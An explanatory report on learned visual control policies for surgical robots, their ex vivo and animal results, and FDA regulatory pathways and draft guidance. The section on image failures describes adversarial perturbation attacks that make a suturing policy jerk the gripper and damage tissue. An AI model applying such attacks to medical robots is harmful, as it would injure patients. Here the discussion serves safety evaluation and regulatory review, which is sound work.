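# Safety evidence for learned control in surgical robots, and the place of adversarial robustness in regulatory review

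## How learned control works in surgical robots and where it stands

In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon operates through a machine instead of holding the instruments. The surgeon sits at a console, usually in the same room as the patient, and robotic arms repeat the surgeon's hand movements inside the body. Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci is the best-known system. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports over 11,000 installed machines and more than 20 million procedures by the end of 2025. A person moves the instruments on all of these machines.

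Several research groups are now training neural networks to take over part of the instrument movement in surgical robots. The network receives the camera image and outputs the instrument's next motion. Engineers cannot read such a network line by line as they would a conventional control program, so the evidence for its safety has to come largely from tests. Regulators and developers have not settled which tests are needed or how many.

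### From the surgeon's hands to a trained function

Most of the experiments below ran on the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a laboratory version of the commercial robot. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up. The operator views a 3D image at the console and holds two hand controllers. Foot pedals adjust the camera and work a clutch, which uncouples the hands from the instruments so that the operator can shift to a more comfortable position. The patient's side has three arms for instruments and a fourth for the endoscope, a camera tube 12 mm across with two optical channels for depth. In teleoperation, software reads the hand controllers many times a second and drives the arms to match. In remote teleoperation, the console is outside the operating room, and a network carries video to the operator and commands to the robot.

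A policy, in robotics, is a function from what the robot senses to what it does next. A learned visual policy is one whose main input is camera images and whose behaviour comes from training, and it takes the place of the hand controllers for some stretch of the operation. Jin and colleagues write it in the standard form. At time step $t$ the policy receives an image $i_t$ and the joint readings $p_t$, and returns an action:

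$$a_t = \pi_\theta(i_t, p_t)$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which are set during training and stay fixed during use. In their experiments, the image measures 224 × 224 pixels and the action is seven numbers: three for the arm's position, three for the wrist's rotation and one for the jaws. After the arm moves, the camera captures a new image and the function runs again on it.

Engineers call this a closed loop. It lets the policy correct a missed grasp, but small errors can also grow. A slightly wrong motion leads to an image slightly unlike anything in the training data, which may make the next motion worse.

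Joint readings are of limited help when the image misleads the policy. Lin, Li and Au (2025), in *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots*, point out that slack in the mechanism and imprecise sensors make the da Vinci's own estimate of its instruments' positions unreliable, while surgical grasping needs millimetre precision. The policy therefore depends mostly on the image, but they estimate that only about 1% of the pixels in a typical surgical view belong to the object the robot has to grasp.

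The weights are usually learned by imitation. A person teleoperates the robot through the task many times while a computer records the images, joint readings and the person's actions. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to bring the policy's output on the recorded observations close to what the person did. The simplest version minimises the average of $\|\pi_\theta(o) - a\|^2$ over all recorded pairs of observation $o$ and action $a$. This average does not measure tissue damage. A very low training error means that the policy reproduces the demonstrations well in the situations they covered. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, describes imitation policies as brittle outside those situations.

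The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, usually in simulation. Lin and colleagues trained a grasping policy this way and then moved it to a real robot. It succeeded in 65% of attempts, both on phantoms (artificial tissue models) and in a scene with a pig's stomach ex vivo (outside the body). The method avoids the need for hundreds of human demonstrations, but it depends on how well the simulator matches the real scene.

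### Three kinds of policy

The Action Chunking Transformer (ACT) limits growing errors by predicting less often, which gives the arm fewer chances to drift. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, takes the current images and joint readings and outputs a chunk of future actions, perhaps a second or two of motion, instead of the single action a simpler policy would output. During training, a second network compresses each demonstration into a small "style" variable that absorbs differences between demonstrations. In use, the software sets this variable to a fixed value. Many implementations also request a new chunk at every step and average the overlapping predictions to smooth the motion. Without the averaging, the arm executes part of each chunk without using a new image.

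Diffusion Policy borrows its method from image generators. It starts from a sequence of random numbers in place of actions and cleans that sequence up in steps. At each step $k$ a network estimates the noise $\hat n_\theta$ that remains, given the observation $o$, and the software subtracts a portion of it:

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^k - \gamma\,\hat n_\theta(o, A^k, k)\right) + \text{a little fresh noise}$$

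The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ control the size of the steps. After the last step, $A^0$ is a usable motion. The robot executes the first part of it, and the process starts over. This approach is attractive because demonstrators often handle the same situation in different ways. If half of them pass a needle to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, a policy that minimises squared error may learn the average and steer into the obstacle, whereas a diffusion policy can produce a motion that passes on one side. However, the repeated passes through the network take time.

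A vision-language-action model extends a large network, already trained on images and text (often from the web), to produce robot motions. It takes one or more images and a written instruction as input, so a single model can serve many tasks. One example is π0, from the company Physical Intelligence. Broad pretraining did not transfer smoothly to surgery. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-H-Embodiment* that on SutureBot, a suturing benchmark, several general-purpose models including π0 did significantly worse than an ACT policy trained from scratch on about six hours of surgical data. They try to reverse that result with more surgical data.

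### Programmed motion, advice and the levels of autonomy

A robot can move by itself without any learned policy. Some orthopaedic robots mill bone along a path that software computes from a scan before the operation, so an engineer can state in advance where the cutter will go. Other designs combine learned and fixed components. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes camera-holding robots in which a neural network locates the instruments and a fixed rule then centres the view on them. An error by the network still moves the robot, but the rule limits how it can move.

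Researchers disagree about which design suits surgery. Gao and colleagues argue that opaque methods are unsuitable for clinical use, because a surgeon who cannot anticipate the robot's next move will hesitate. Lin and colleagues criticize systems that first estimate an object's position and then plan a motion, because these tend to need a geometric model of the object, fail when blood or fogging hides it, and represent soft tissue badly. Both criticisms seem fair, and a manufacturer that chooses learned control accepts opacity to avoid the problems Lin and colleagues describe.

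Some software only displays advice. It may outline the bile duct on a screen or warn that an instrument is close to a vessel, and a wrong outline affects the patient only if a surgeon acts on it. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology* identifies this kind of software as the near-term opportunity, with uses in anatomy recognition, navigation and error detection.

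Papers in the field usually place systems on a scale of autonomy that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues set out in *Science Robotics* in 2017:

- Level 0, no autonomy: the robot follows the operator's commands.
- Level 1, robot assistance: the operator stays in continuous control while the machine guides or constrains the motion.
- Level 2, task autonomy: the operator starts a particular task and the robot carries it out.
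- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the system generates plans, and the operator selects or approves one.
- Level 4, high autonomy: the system makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision.
- Level 5, full autonomy: the robot performs the operation without a human.

The scale is inexact. Nelson and colleagues put today's surgical robots at Level 1, while *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, puts most commercial systems at Level 0. Both are probably describing much the same machines, and they may differ on whether features such as tremor filtering count as assistance. The levels also don't indicate how a robot produces its motion. A milling robot that follows a precomputed path and one that sutures using a neural network could both be Level 2, yet be supported by very different evidence.

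In 2024 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, and Gary Guthart of Intuitive proposed the term "augmented dexterity" for robots that help surgeons with repetitive tasks under close human supervision. Jin and colleagues, including Goldberg, call it a more palatable alternative to "supervised autonomy". The surgeon might hand over one stitch or the removal of one piece of dead tissue, watch, and take back control if something looks wrong. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) applies a similar idea where the surgeon isn't at a console. The robot handles the thread while a human surgeon sews, and the study concludes that this kind of help is a feasible target for imitation learning. Augmented dexterity makes the surgeon's attention part of the safety argument, so a developer would have to measure whether a person can notice a bad motion and stop it in time.

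### What the robots have done so far

The most prominent result comes from the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H). *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system succeeded without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders tested ex vivo, none of which were in the training set.

The robot clipped and cut the two tubes that connect the gallbladder to the body. This is one phase of a gallbladder-removal procedure, though Nordqvist, like many journalists, describes it as the procedure itself. Hansen and colleagues, who published the training data, divide the phase into 17 tasks: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight return movements. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then does the same on the right. After each clip or cut, the arm returns to a home position, where the clip applier gets a new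 clip or is replaced by the scissors.

How the organs were prepared matters as much as the count. Before the training recordings, people dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly separated. In a human patient, much of the danger lies in that dissection. A third arm held the organ nearly vertical, and the endoscope stayed still. The team excluded about 10% of organs because the artery crossed the duct or branched. In clinical use, someone would have to recognise such anatomy beforehand and keep the robot away from it.

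SRT-H consists of two policies. The high-level policy uses images of the scene to produce a task instruction in words, a corrective instruction (such as "move the left gripper closer to me") and a flag that selects which of the two to pass on. The low-level policy turns the selected instruction, together with the images, into motion. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the team taught it to recover by having operators deliberately put the robot into bad positions, for instance after a missed grasp, and record the way out. The page also shows three moments from the robot's own runs when a corrective instruction brought the arm back, after the clip applier had targeted both tubes at once, after it had overshot, and after the grasper had missed the gallbladder.

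Recovering from errors matters because small failure rates compound over a sequence of tasks. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 99% of the time, independently and with no second attempts, the full sequence would succeed about 84% of the time. How much confidence we can draw from eight organs is a separate statistical question.

The training set held more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 organs, about 20 hours of data. Nordqvist writes that the system learned from videos of surgeons, but Hansen and colleagues say that two non-clinical research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, gave the demonstrations at the console. To reuse each organ, they used clips that did not latch and stopped the scissors short of closing until the final repetition. Software added the closing motion afterwards. These methods do not count against the experiment, which was difficult.

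Open-H-Embodiment, from April 2026, addresses the shortage of data. Nelson and colleagues pooled 780 hours of video with matching records of robot motion, in 119 datasets from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. About 499 of those hours record surgeons controlling robots in operations on human patients, nearly all with one commercial robot, CMR Surgical's Versius. They used the data to adapt an NVIDIA vision-language-action model to surgery and named the result GR00T-H.

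On SutureBot, which uses a silicone pad in place of tissue, GR00T-H completed the whole sequence from picking up the needle to tying the knot in 5 of 20 trials. ACT, the unadapted NVIDIA model and a fourth policy completed none. All four did fairly well on the early steps but failed more often as the sequence went on. The steepest drop came at the throw, where the needle passes through the pad, which GR00T-H got through in 12 trials and ACT in 4. When the team changed the wound and the lighting, GR00T-H averaged 54% success across separate subtasks, compared with 30% for the unadapted model and 5% for ACT.

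The team then moved to pork belly and split one suture into 29 subtasks, with ten attempts at each. The average success rate was 64%. Needle pickup and knot tying were perfect or close to it, while the two cutting steps succeeded 2 and 3 times out of 10. Because the 64% is an average over steps, it is a poor guide to the chance of finishing a suture. Multiplying the success rates of ten of the harder steps listed in the paper, assuming the steps are independent and allow no retries, gives a chance of roughly 1 in 4,500 of completing all ten.

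Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the policy cannot detect torn tissue, a failed instrument or a patient who moves, and that nobody yet knows how it performs on living tissue. They want animal studies before anyone considers human use. They also noticed that ACT performed worse than in its originally published tests after months of instrument wear and wrist camera replacements. A hospital robot's instruments would also wear, and its cameras would also need replacing.

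In September 2026 Gao and colleagues reported complete kidney removals in live pigs with a robot that controlled the camera autonomously and provided better views than a human assistant did. Surgeons did all the cutting. The robot used neural networks to interpret the scene and an explicit calculation to decide whether to move the camera or wait. The paper also cites earlier animal work on suturing and gauze retrieval, and a 2026 study of autonomous injections into the retina. It wrongly lists SRT-H as work in live animals, when the gallbladders in that study were ex vivo. Nelson and colleagues credit advances in robot learning for the retraction of tissue and packing of gauze in live animals, so learned control has probably already moved instruments in living tissue for short tasks. No published trial appears to have let a learned policy move instruments in a human patient.

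No device on the market seems to move instruments in tissue by a learned policy. Jin and colleagues describe such policies as not yet in clinical deployment. Nordqvist, writing in September 2026, reports that surgeons control both camera and instruments on da Vinci systems, and that the newest model's force feedback and extra computing power have not changed this. According to the *Nature Reviews Urology* article he cites, the more advanced demonstrations of soft-tissue autonomy have been only in ex vivo and animal studies. The FDA has cleared Moon Surgical's Maestro, an assistant robot, but it holds the camera and instruments for the surgeon, which is a different function from moving instruments in tissue by a learned policy. These are general statements about the field, and nobody cited here checked the clearance records device by device, so a narrow exception is possible.

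### Two ways for an image to go wrong

A policy that acts on images can fail when the images change. A natural disturbance is an unplanned change, such as smoke from a cautery tool, blood on the lens, glare or a shift in lighting. Gao and colleagues saw a mild case in a network that recognised the phase of an operation. When blood or smoke blocked the view and the surgeon paused, the network sometimes classified the pause as active work. It correctly identified 74% of idle moments, compared with 87% to 97% for the active phases. They judged the error harmless, which is reasonable for a robot that holds a camera, but the same error would be more serious in a robot that holds scissors.

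An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone has chosen in order to make the model fail. In the notation above, the attacker replaces the image $i_t$ with $i_t + \delta_t$ and the robot executes

$$a'_t = \pi_\theta(i_t + \delta_t,\; p_t), \qquad \|\delta_t\| \le \epsilon$$

The limit $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget, is often small enough that a person watching the video would not notice the change. Jin and colleagues, who have tested such attacks on surgical policies, give the example of a robot suturing pig liver. The altered image makes the gripper pull back suddenly while it is working with the needle, which permanently deforms the tissue.

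Smoke and adversarial perturbations can look alike on a screen, and an attacker can even shape a perturbation to resemble a change in lighting. But an attacker searches the permitted changes for the one that does the most damage, whereas smoke does not depend on the network's weights. A policy could therefore work well in thick smoke and still fail under an adversarial change too faint to see. Such a failure does not show how often the policy would fail in routine surgery.

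A regulator reviewing a learned control policy will probably see success rates from tests on phantoms and animal tissue, perhaps some tests with smoke or poor lighting, and possibly a study of adversarial attacks. The regulator has to decide what evidence would justify using the policy on a patient.

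## Settling which regulatory route applies

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, and the evidence it expects depends on the device's legal route. On one route, the manufacturer compares its device with another already on the market. On another, it has to establish safety and effectiveness without relying on such a comparison, usually with a clinical trial. A company with a learned policy would want to know which route applies before paying for animal studies or clinical trials. No FDA guidance specifies the route for learned control of surgical instruments, so the company has to infer it from the general rules, a few comparable devices and public statements by FDA staff.

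### Intended use and risk class

The company starts by writing down the intended use: what the device does, in which procedures, and who operates it. The wording matters. Shapiro and Mullen (2021) observed in *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* that the FDA had stopped clearing new surgical robots as general tools and now cleared them for specific indications. The two lawyers disapproved because they thought the agency had begun to treat robots almost like therapies responsible for a patient's long-term outcome.

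The distinctions can be fine. The FDA's page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* lists prostate removal among the common robotic procedures, but also states that the agency has authorised no surgical robot specifically for preventing or treating cancer. A manufacturer therefore cannot market its robot as a cancer treatment, even though a surgeon may use it to remove a cancerous prostate.

A company that wanted to sell something like SRT-H, the gallbladder system, could claim that the robot "assists in gallbladder removal", or only that it clips and cuts two tubes that a surgeon has already exposed. For the broad claim, the company would need evidence about dissection, which people did by hand in that experiment. It wouldn't need that evidence for the narrow claim, but it would still have to say what happens in patients whose artery crosses the duct, since the researchers left such organs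 out.

The next step is to determine the device's risk class. The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). All three are subject to general controls, such as registration and rules on manufacturing quality. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the agency writes for a specific type of device. In a notice for a 2015 workshop, the FDA (2015) described robotically-assisted surgical devices as class II. It uses that term for software-controlled surgical systems that a practitioner directs. The classification covers a robot that follows a surgeon's hand movements, but it does not automatically extend to the same robot when a neural network replaces the surgeon's control.

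### Three pathways and a permit for trials

Most class II devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer has to show "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the data must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests alone are often enough, although the FDA may ask for animal or clinical data.

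A device with no suitable predicate falls into class III by default, whatever its risk. In a De Novo request, the manufacturer asks the FDA to put it in class I or II instead, arguing that general and special controls are enough to manage the risk. If the FDA agrees, the device becomes a predicate for others. The FDA's *Classification of the Mountable Electromechanical Surgical System for Transluminal Approaches* is an example from surgical robotics. Memic Innovative Surgery filed its request for the Hominis robot in April 2019, and the agency's order created a new device type. A later manufacturer with a substantially equivalent robot can use a 510(k), which the order describes as less burdensome.

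The De Novo pathway can still require a lot of evidence. MIRA, a miniature table-mounted robot for bowel surgery, was authorised this way. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System*, which reproduces FDA data, reports that the special controls include clinical performance testing and that users must complete a training programme specific to the device. Johnson & Johnson's Ottava received De Novo authorisation in July 2026, after a clinical trial that began with gastric bypass operations. It needed patient data even though a surgeon operates it from a console, much as surgeons have operated the da Vinci for more than two decades. A robot that moves its own scissors is unlikely to face lighter requirements.

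The third pathway is premarket approval (PMA), the normal one for class III devices. The manufacturer cannot rely on a predicate and must give the FDA reasonable assurance, from valid scientific evidence about this particular device, that it is safe and effective. A humanitarian exemption exists for devices that serve fewer than 8,000 US patients a year, and it requires the manufacturer to show only that the probable benefit outweighs the risk, but gallbladder removal is far too common to qualify.

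A company that needs a trial before any of these submissions must get permission to use an unauthorised device on people. For a device that poses significant risk, the FDA grants this as an investigational device exemption. Surgeons in Florida are using one to study remote surgery. UA.News' *Florida surgeon removes patient's prostate from 35 miles away*, relaying *The Guardian*, reports that Vipul Patel operated on a patient in Minneola from a console in Celebration, after ten earlier procedures in the same study between Orlando and Luanda, Angola. Another surgeon stayed beside the patient. The exemption does not mean that the FDA considers the system ready for sale. The first human trial of a learned policy in the United States would almost certainly need the same permission, and perhaps a second surgeon beside the patient.

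### When added autonomy changes the class

The clearest public hint about the regulatory route for learned control is in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a set of conference slides. Agler presented them to military medical researchers in August as deputy director of the FDA office that reviews surgical devices. According to one slide, "Classification may change when autonomy is added", and a former class II device may require PMA. The slides don't bind the agency, but they come from the office that would probably handle the file, and they match what one would expect from the law.

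If a company adds a suturing policy to a class II teleoperated robot, the legal steps would go roughly as follows. The company files a 510(k) with the original robot as predicate and argues that the intended use, suturing tissue, hasn't changed. The reviewers then ask whether the new technology raises different questions of safety. It does, because the original robot didn't have to recognise the edge of a wound. The FDA finds the device not substantially equivalent, which puts it in class III by default. The company can then file a De Novo request if it thinks special controls could manage the risk, or otherwise apply for PMA.

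Agler lists six risks that autonomy may introduce:

- The machine carries out an error before the user can interrupt it.
- The patient comes to harm, for instance through uncontrolled bleeding.
- Users distrust the system and reject it, which removes the benefit.
- The system fails to adapt to unusual anatomy or changing conditions.
- Clinicians defer to the machine when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias.
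- Users lose track of what the patient and device are doing, and so intervene badly when they have to.

Half of the FDA official's concerns are about the surgeon. Efforts to reduce automation bias could also increase rejection, since a warning that makes surgeons more vigilant could make them switch the system off. A developer who reports only the robot's success rate leaves out much of what worries the official.

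Agler lists six possible mitigations for the six risks: human factors testing (studies of how real users handle the device), bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, and algorithm validation. She doesn't pair them with the risks or say how much of each would be enough. "Algorithm validation" could mean anything from a test on held-out images to a full study of how the policy behaves in smoke. The list is useful mainly as an outline for a regulatory file.

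### What the Maestro clearance does and does not carry over

Autonomy does not always require a PMA. The FDA used the 510(k) route to clear Moon Surgical's Maestro (K242323), a surgical robot that moves partly by itself. Maestro has a learned function that recognises and tracks instruments in the camera image. As Agler describes it, the system then moves the camera autonomously to keep a designated instrument in the centre of the view.

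Agler compares it with Covidien's Instrument Exit Point on Touch Surgery Aide (K253984), which also uses machine learning to track instruments. When an instrument leaves the picture, the Covidien software marks on the screen where it went, but moves nothing. The other product performs a similar recognition task, and its output drives a motor. Both went through 510(k), so the FDA can evidently accept learned recognition that leads directly to motion, at least when the thing that moves is a camera.

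It is easy to see why a camera is the simpler case. Maestro's tracker has a target that an engineer can write down. If $c$ is the centre of the image and $m_t$ is the position of the instrument at time $t$, the tracking error is

$$e_t = \|m_t - c\|$$

and a test team can measure it in every frame. The team can record how often the tracker loses the instrument, how long it takes to find it again, and how far the view drifts in smoke. It can also put surgeons in front of the system and see whether they take back control without trouble. If the camera wanders, the surgeon loses the view, stops and corrects it. The endoscope can still bump into tissue, so the hazard isn't zero, but most errors leave time to recover.

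Some of that evidence would be useful to a company with a cutting or suturing policy. Tests of whether a network still recognises instruments through blood and glare are relevant to any policy that has to locate its own instruments, provided the cameras and instruments are the same. Studies of the override would show whether users can find and work the control. Electrical safety, sterilisation and the general software records hardly depend on whether a person or software directs the arm.

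The central result would not carry over to cutting or suturing. Keeping a view centred is not evidence that a policy can pick the right tube or drive a needle to the right depth. Suturing also has no simple counterpart to $e_t$, because several different motions may be correct and one that looks nearly correct may tear the tissue. The tolerance for error is smaller too, since a camera pointed one centimetre off-centre still shows the operating field, while a blade one centimetre off may be on the bile duct. In an override study with a camera, the surgeon can react after the error becomes visible, but with scissors the harm may already be done by then.

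Maestro would make a poor predicate for the same reasons. Its intended use is holding and moving equipment for the surgeon, so a cutting policy fails the first half of the 510(k) test, which requires the same intended use. Compared with a teleoperated da Vinci, the policy passes the first half but fails the second, because a network raises questions that the da Vinci's control does not. The FDA also does not let a company take the intended use from the da Vinci and the technology from Maestro, which it calls a split predicate.

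This leaves De Novo as the plausible route for a modest function whose mistakes are usually reversible, such as holding tissue aside or tying a knot in thread that a surgeon has already placed. PMA seems more likely for cutting near the bile duct. Both judgements are based on the rules and the few precedents, and the FDA could decide otherwise in either case.

### Asking the agency before testing

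A company unsure which route applies can put specific questions to the FDA through a Pre-Submission before it files for marketing. Agler urges developers of autonomous functions to do this early, because a surprise about classification late in development is expensive. The agency sends written feedback within 70 days, or five days before a scheduled meeting if that comes sooner. Meetings usually take place 70 to 75 days after the request arrives. A company can also make a separate request, which takes 90 days, for a formal letter on how risky a planned study is and therefore whether it needs an investigational device exemption.

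The obvious questions for a learned policy are whether the FDA regards the function as autonomous, which pathway it expects, and whether it knows of a predicate. The company should probably also bring its test plan, and could ask how many animals the agency expects to see, whether simulated trials count towards the total, and whether a retrained network would need new animal work. The agency's feedback will tend to be vague if the company's description is vague, which is another reason to settle the intended use first.

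### The September 2026 draft guidance

In late September 2026 the FDA published its first draft guidance on surgical robots, which sets out what manufacturers should include in a premarket submission, their application for permission to sell a device. Guidance describes the agency's current thinking and does not have the force of law, even once final. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that the 50-page draft covers system stability and latency, instrument motion and position, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training.

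Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), written for customers of a liability insurer, explains the scope of the FDA's draft guidance. The draft recommends clinical and non-clinical tests for teleoperated, software-controlled systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots, remotely teleoperated robots and interventional catheters, though the FDA says some of the recommendations may be relevant to autonomous and remote systems.

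It is unclear whether the draft covers augmented dexterity, which involves both "supervision" (in scope) and "autonomous" action (out of scope). A policy that places one stitch while a surgeon watches could arguably fall in either category. A cautious manufacturer would assume that it is out of scope and use the draft where it fits.

How well it fits depends on the topic. Take latency. In a teleoperated robot this is the delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument. A policy has no hand to start the clock, so the delay that matters runs from a change in the scene to the instrument's response:

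$$T = T_{\text{camera}} + T_{\text{network}} + T_{\text{wait}} + T_{\text{arm}}$$

The first two terms are the time to capture and process the image, and the last is the time the arm takes to respond. $T_{\text{wait}}$ is the time the arm spends finishing motions the policy has already chosen. If a policy outputs one-second chunks and executes each to the end, $T_{\text{wait}}$ can be up to a second. At 10 mm per second, the instrument could travel up to a centimetre before it reacted to a bleeding vessel. The same robot might still pass a strict test of hand-to-instrument delay.

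Position control tests have a similar problem. A test engineer checks a teleoperated robot by comparing where the instrument went with where the surgeon sent it. The engineer can run the same test on a learned policy, using the network's command as the reference, but the test doesn't measure whether that command was right, so a robot that steers accurately into the wrong tube will pass. The test is still necessary because a good policy cannot compensate for an arm that doesn't follow its commands accurately.

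Visualisation tests usually establish that a surgeon can see well enough to operate. A learned policy may receive a far coarser image, like the policies that Jin and colleagues attacked. Detail that the surgeon can see at the console may be lost when the image is shrunk, so a company would need to test the image in the form the network receives.

Sterilisation doesn't raise this difficulty, but surgeon training does, because learning to operate the robot doesn't teach a surgeon to watch it operate and judge when to step in.

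*Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in the draft guidance, align the draft with other FDA guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and evaluation by simulation.

The last two matter more for learned policies than for the robots the draft covers. Living tissue bleeds, breathes and moves, which changes the image the policy acts on, and bench tests on silicone leave this out. With a teleoperated robot, the surgeon handles most of these changes, so a company can make a fair case for using fewer animals. That case is weaker for a learned policy. In simulation, a developer can run thousands of trials and include rare anatomy without harming anything, but the results are reliable only to the extent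 that the simulator matches real tissue. The FDA would presumably want evidence of that match before accepting simulated trials for a policy.

The groups may have a point about cybersecurity for ordinary robots, where a long list of requirements can add cost without adding much safety. But a control policy that acts on images gives an attacker one more thing to tamper with, so a requirement that seems excessive for a teleoperated robot may be reasonable for one with learned control.

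Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version of the guidance is among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The final version could change the scope, but nothing so far suggests that it will cover autonomous systems.

### The December workshop

For the systems it left out, the FDA called a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026. The agency's announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invites manufacturers, regulatory specialists, healthcare providers and patients to share their experience, so that the FDA can better evaluate benefits and risks. The page also uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI. Under Executive Order 14434 of September 2026, federal agencies now use this term in place of "artificial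 intelligence", regardless of how capable a device is, and FDA pages may contain either term during the changeover.

According to Medmarc, the agenda covers terminology, key technical considerations, the probable benefits and risks of autonomous and remote operation, and considerations for future policy, including for products still in development. A workable definition of "autonomous" would let a company with a supervised suturing policy determine whether the September draft applies to it, and that affects every later choice about evidence.

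Covering autonomy and remote operation in one workshop is a little awkward. They share some problems, such as what the robot should do when the surgeon's connection fails or attention lapses. But in remote operation a trained surgeon still chooses each motion, and the new risks come mainly from the network and the distance. Evidence that a remote system can handle a dropped signal would be of little use in judging whether a learned policy can distinguish an artery from a duct.

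Government funding for autonomous surgical robots is going ahead before the rules are final. Medmarc also reports that ARPA-H, a US health research agency, will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for these robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. The stroke robots would probably fall outside the September draft, both because they are autonomous and because they are catheters.

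### Guidance on AI software and closed-loop control

Meanwhile, a company can use guidance that the FDA wrote for other devices. The closest match for software is the draft guidance on AI-enabled device software functions that the FDA (2025) issued on 7 January 2025. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor reported that the agency had made finalising it a top priority.

The draft lists the contents of a submission in order. The manufacturer first describes the device, the part AI plays in it, the user interface and the labelling. A risk assessment follows. The manufacturer then explains where its data came from, how it kept training and test data apart, how the model works and how it was developed. Validation results should show performance overall and in relevant subgroups and, where a person works with the software, how the two perform together. The submission ends with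 plans for monitoring, a section on cybersecurity and a summary for the public. King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* notes that the FDA considers the draft most relevant to machine learning, particularly deep neural networks, and that it encourages manufacturers to consider a predetermined change control plan, which would let them make specified changes without a new submission.

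Trade associations complained that this was too much. RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* reports that AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association asked for requirements tailored to different kinds of device, arguing that the draft addresses complex AI and neglects simpler systems. That complaint may be fair for a simple image filter, but a network that controls a needle is among the most complex devices, so its manufacturer would gain little from tailored requirements.

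Test data are harder to handle here than the draft's general scheme suggests. To test software that reads X-rays, a company can set aside a thousand images, run the network on them once and count the mistakes. It can do the same with recorded surgical video by comparing the policy's proposed motions with the surgeon's. But every image in the recording resulted from the surgeon's motions. If the policy had been in control, its first small error would have changed the next image, which the recording doesn't contain. Recorded data can therefore reveal errors at single steps, but to find out whether the policy drifts off course, the company has to run it in simulation, on a bench or in an animal.

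A second document, the FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control, covers devices that measure something in the patient's body and adjust treatment automatically, such as a ventilator that changes the oxygen supply according to the oxygen in the blood. According to RAPS, the earlier draft included a diagram of the loop in which a controller drives an actuator, the actuator acts on the patient, a sensor measures the result, and a comparator checks it against the target. The diagram also marks points where disturbances can enter. The draft also discusses devices that need more than one control algorithm, and what to establish about sensors, including how their delay affects the loop.

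A surgical policy fits most of that diagram. The network is the controller, the arm is the actuator, the tissue takes the patient's place, and the camera is the sensor. Smoke and the patient's breathing are disturbances. An engineer could apply the guidance's method to these parts almost unchanged by measuring the sensor's delay, introducing a disturbance at each point, and checking whether the loop recovers.

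The comparator is where the analogy fails. A ventilator has a target $r$, say 95% oxygen saturation, and a measurement $y(t)$. The controller acts on the difference,

$$e(t) = r - y(t)$$

and a company can show that after a disturbance this difference returns close to zero within so many seconds. A policy trained by imitation has no $r$. Whatever it "aims" at is spread through the weights, and the only numbers it exposes are the next motions. Nor is the position of a needle a physiological variable, so the guidance probably doesn't apply to such a policy in the legal sense. A developer could restore part of the method by defining targets from outside, for example the distance between the planned and actual needle entry, and testing whether the robot brings that distance back down after someone nudges the tissue. This works for some tasks. For dissection it is hard to say what the target would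 be.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

The third document, a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, is the newest and least binding. The FDA published it in August 2026. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy and sets no expectations about evidence. The discussion paper defines a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative methods or models are integral to the output or function.

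That definition might cover some surgical policies, such as Diffusion Policy and vision-language-action models, which draw on the same technology. But the paper's focus on hallucinations and communication suggests it was written mostly with systems that write and talk in mind, and it is unclear whether the definition was meant to include surgical motion. The paper is still useful because it shows how the agency thinks about models too open-ended to test exhaustively.

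Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes how the discussion paper would rate a device's risk on two axes. The first is the device's activity, which ranges from giving information to acting entirely on its own. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. A device under continuous clinician supervision counts as less active than one that acts independently. A control policy that cuts tissue is at the severe end of the second axis whatever the company does, but the company can lower its position on the first by keeping a surgeon in charge who is able to intervene.

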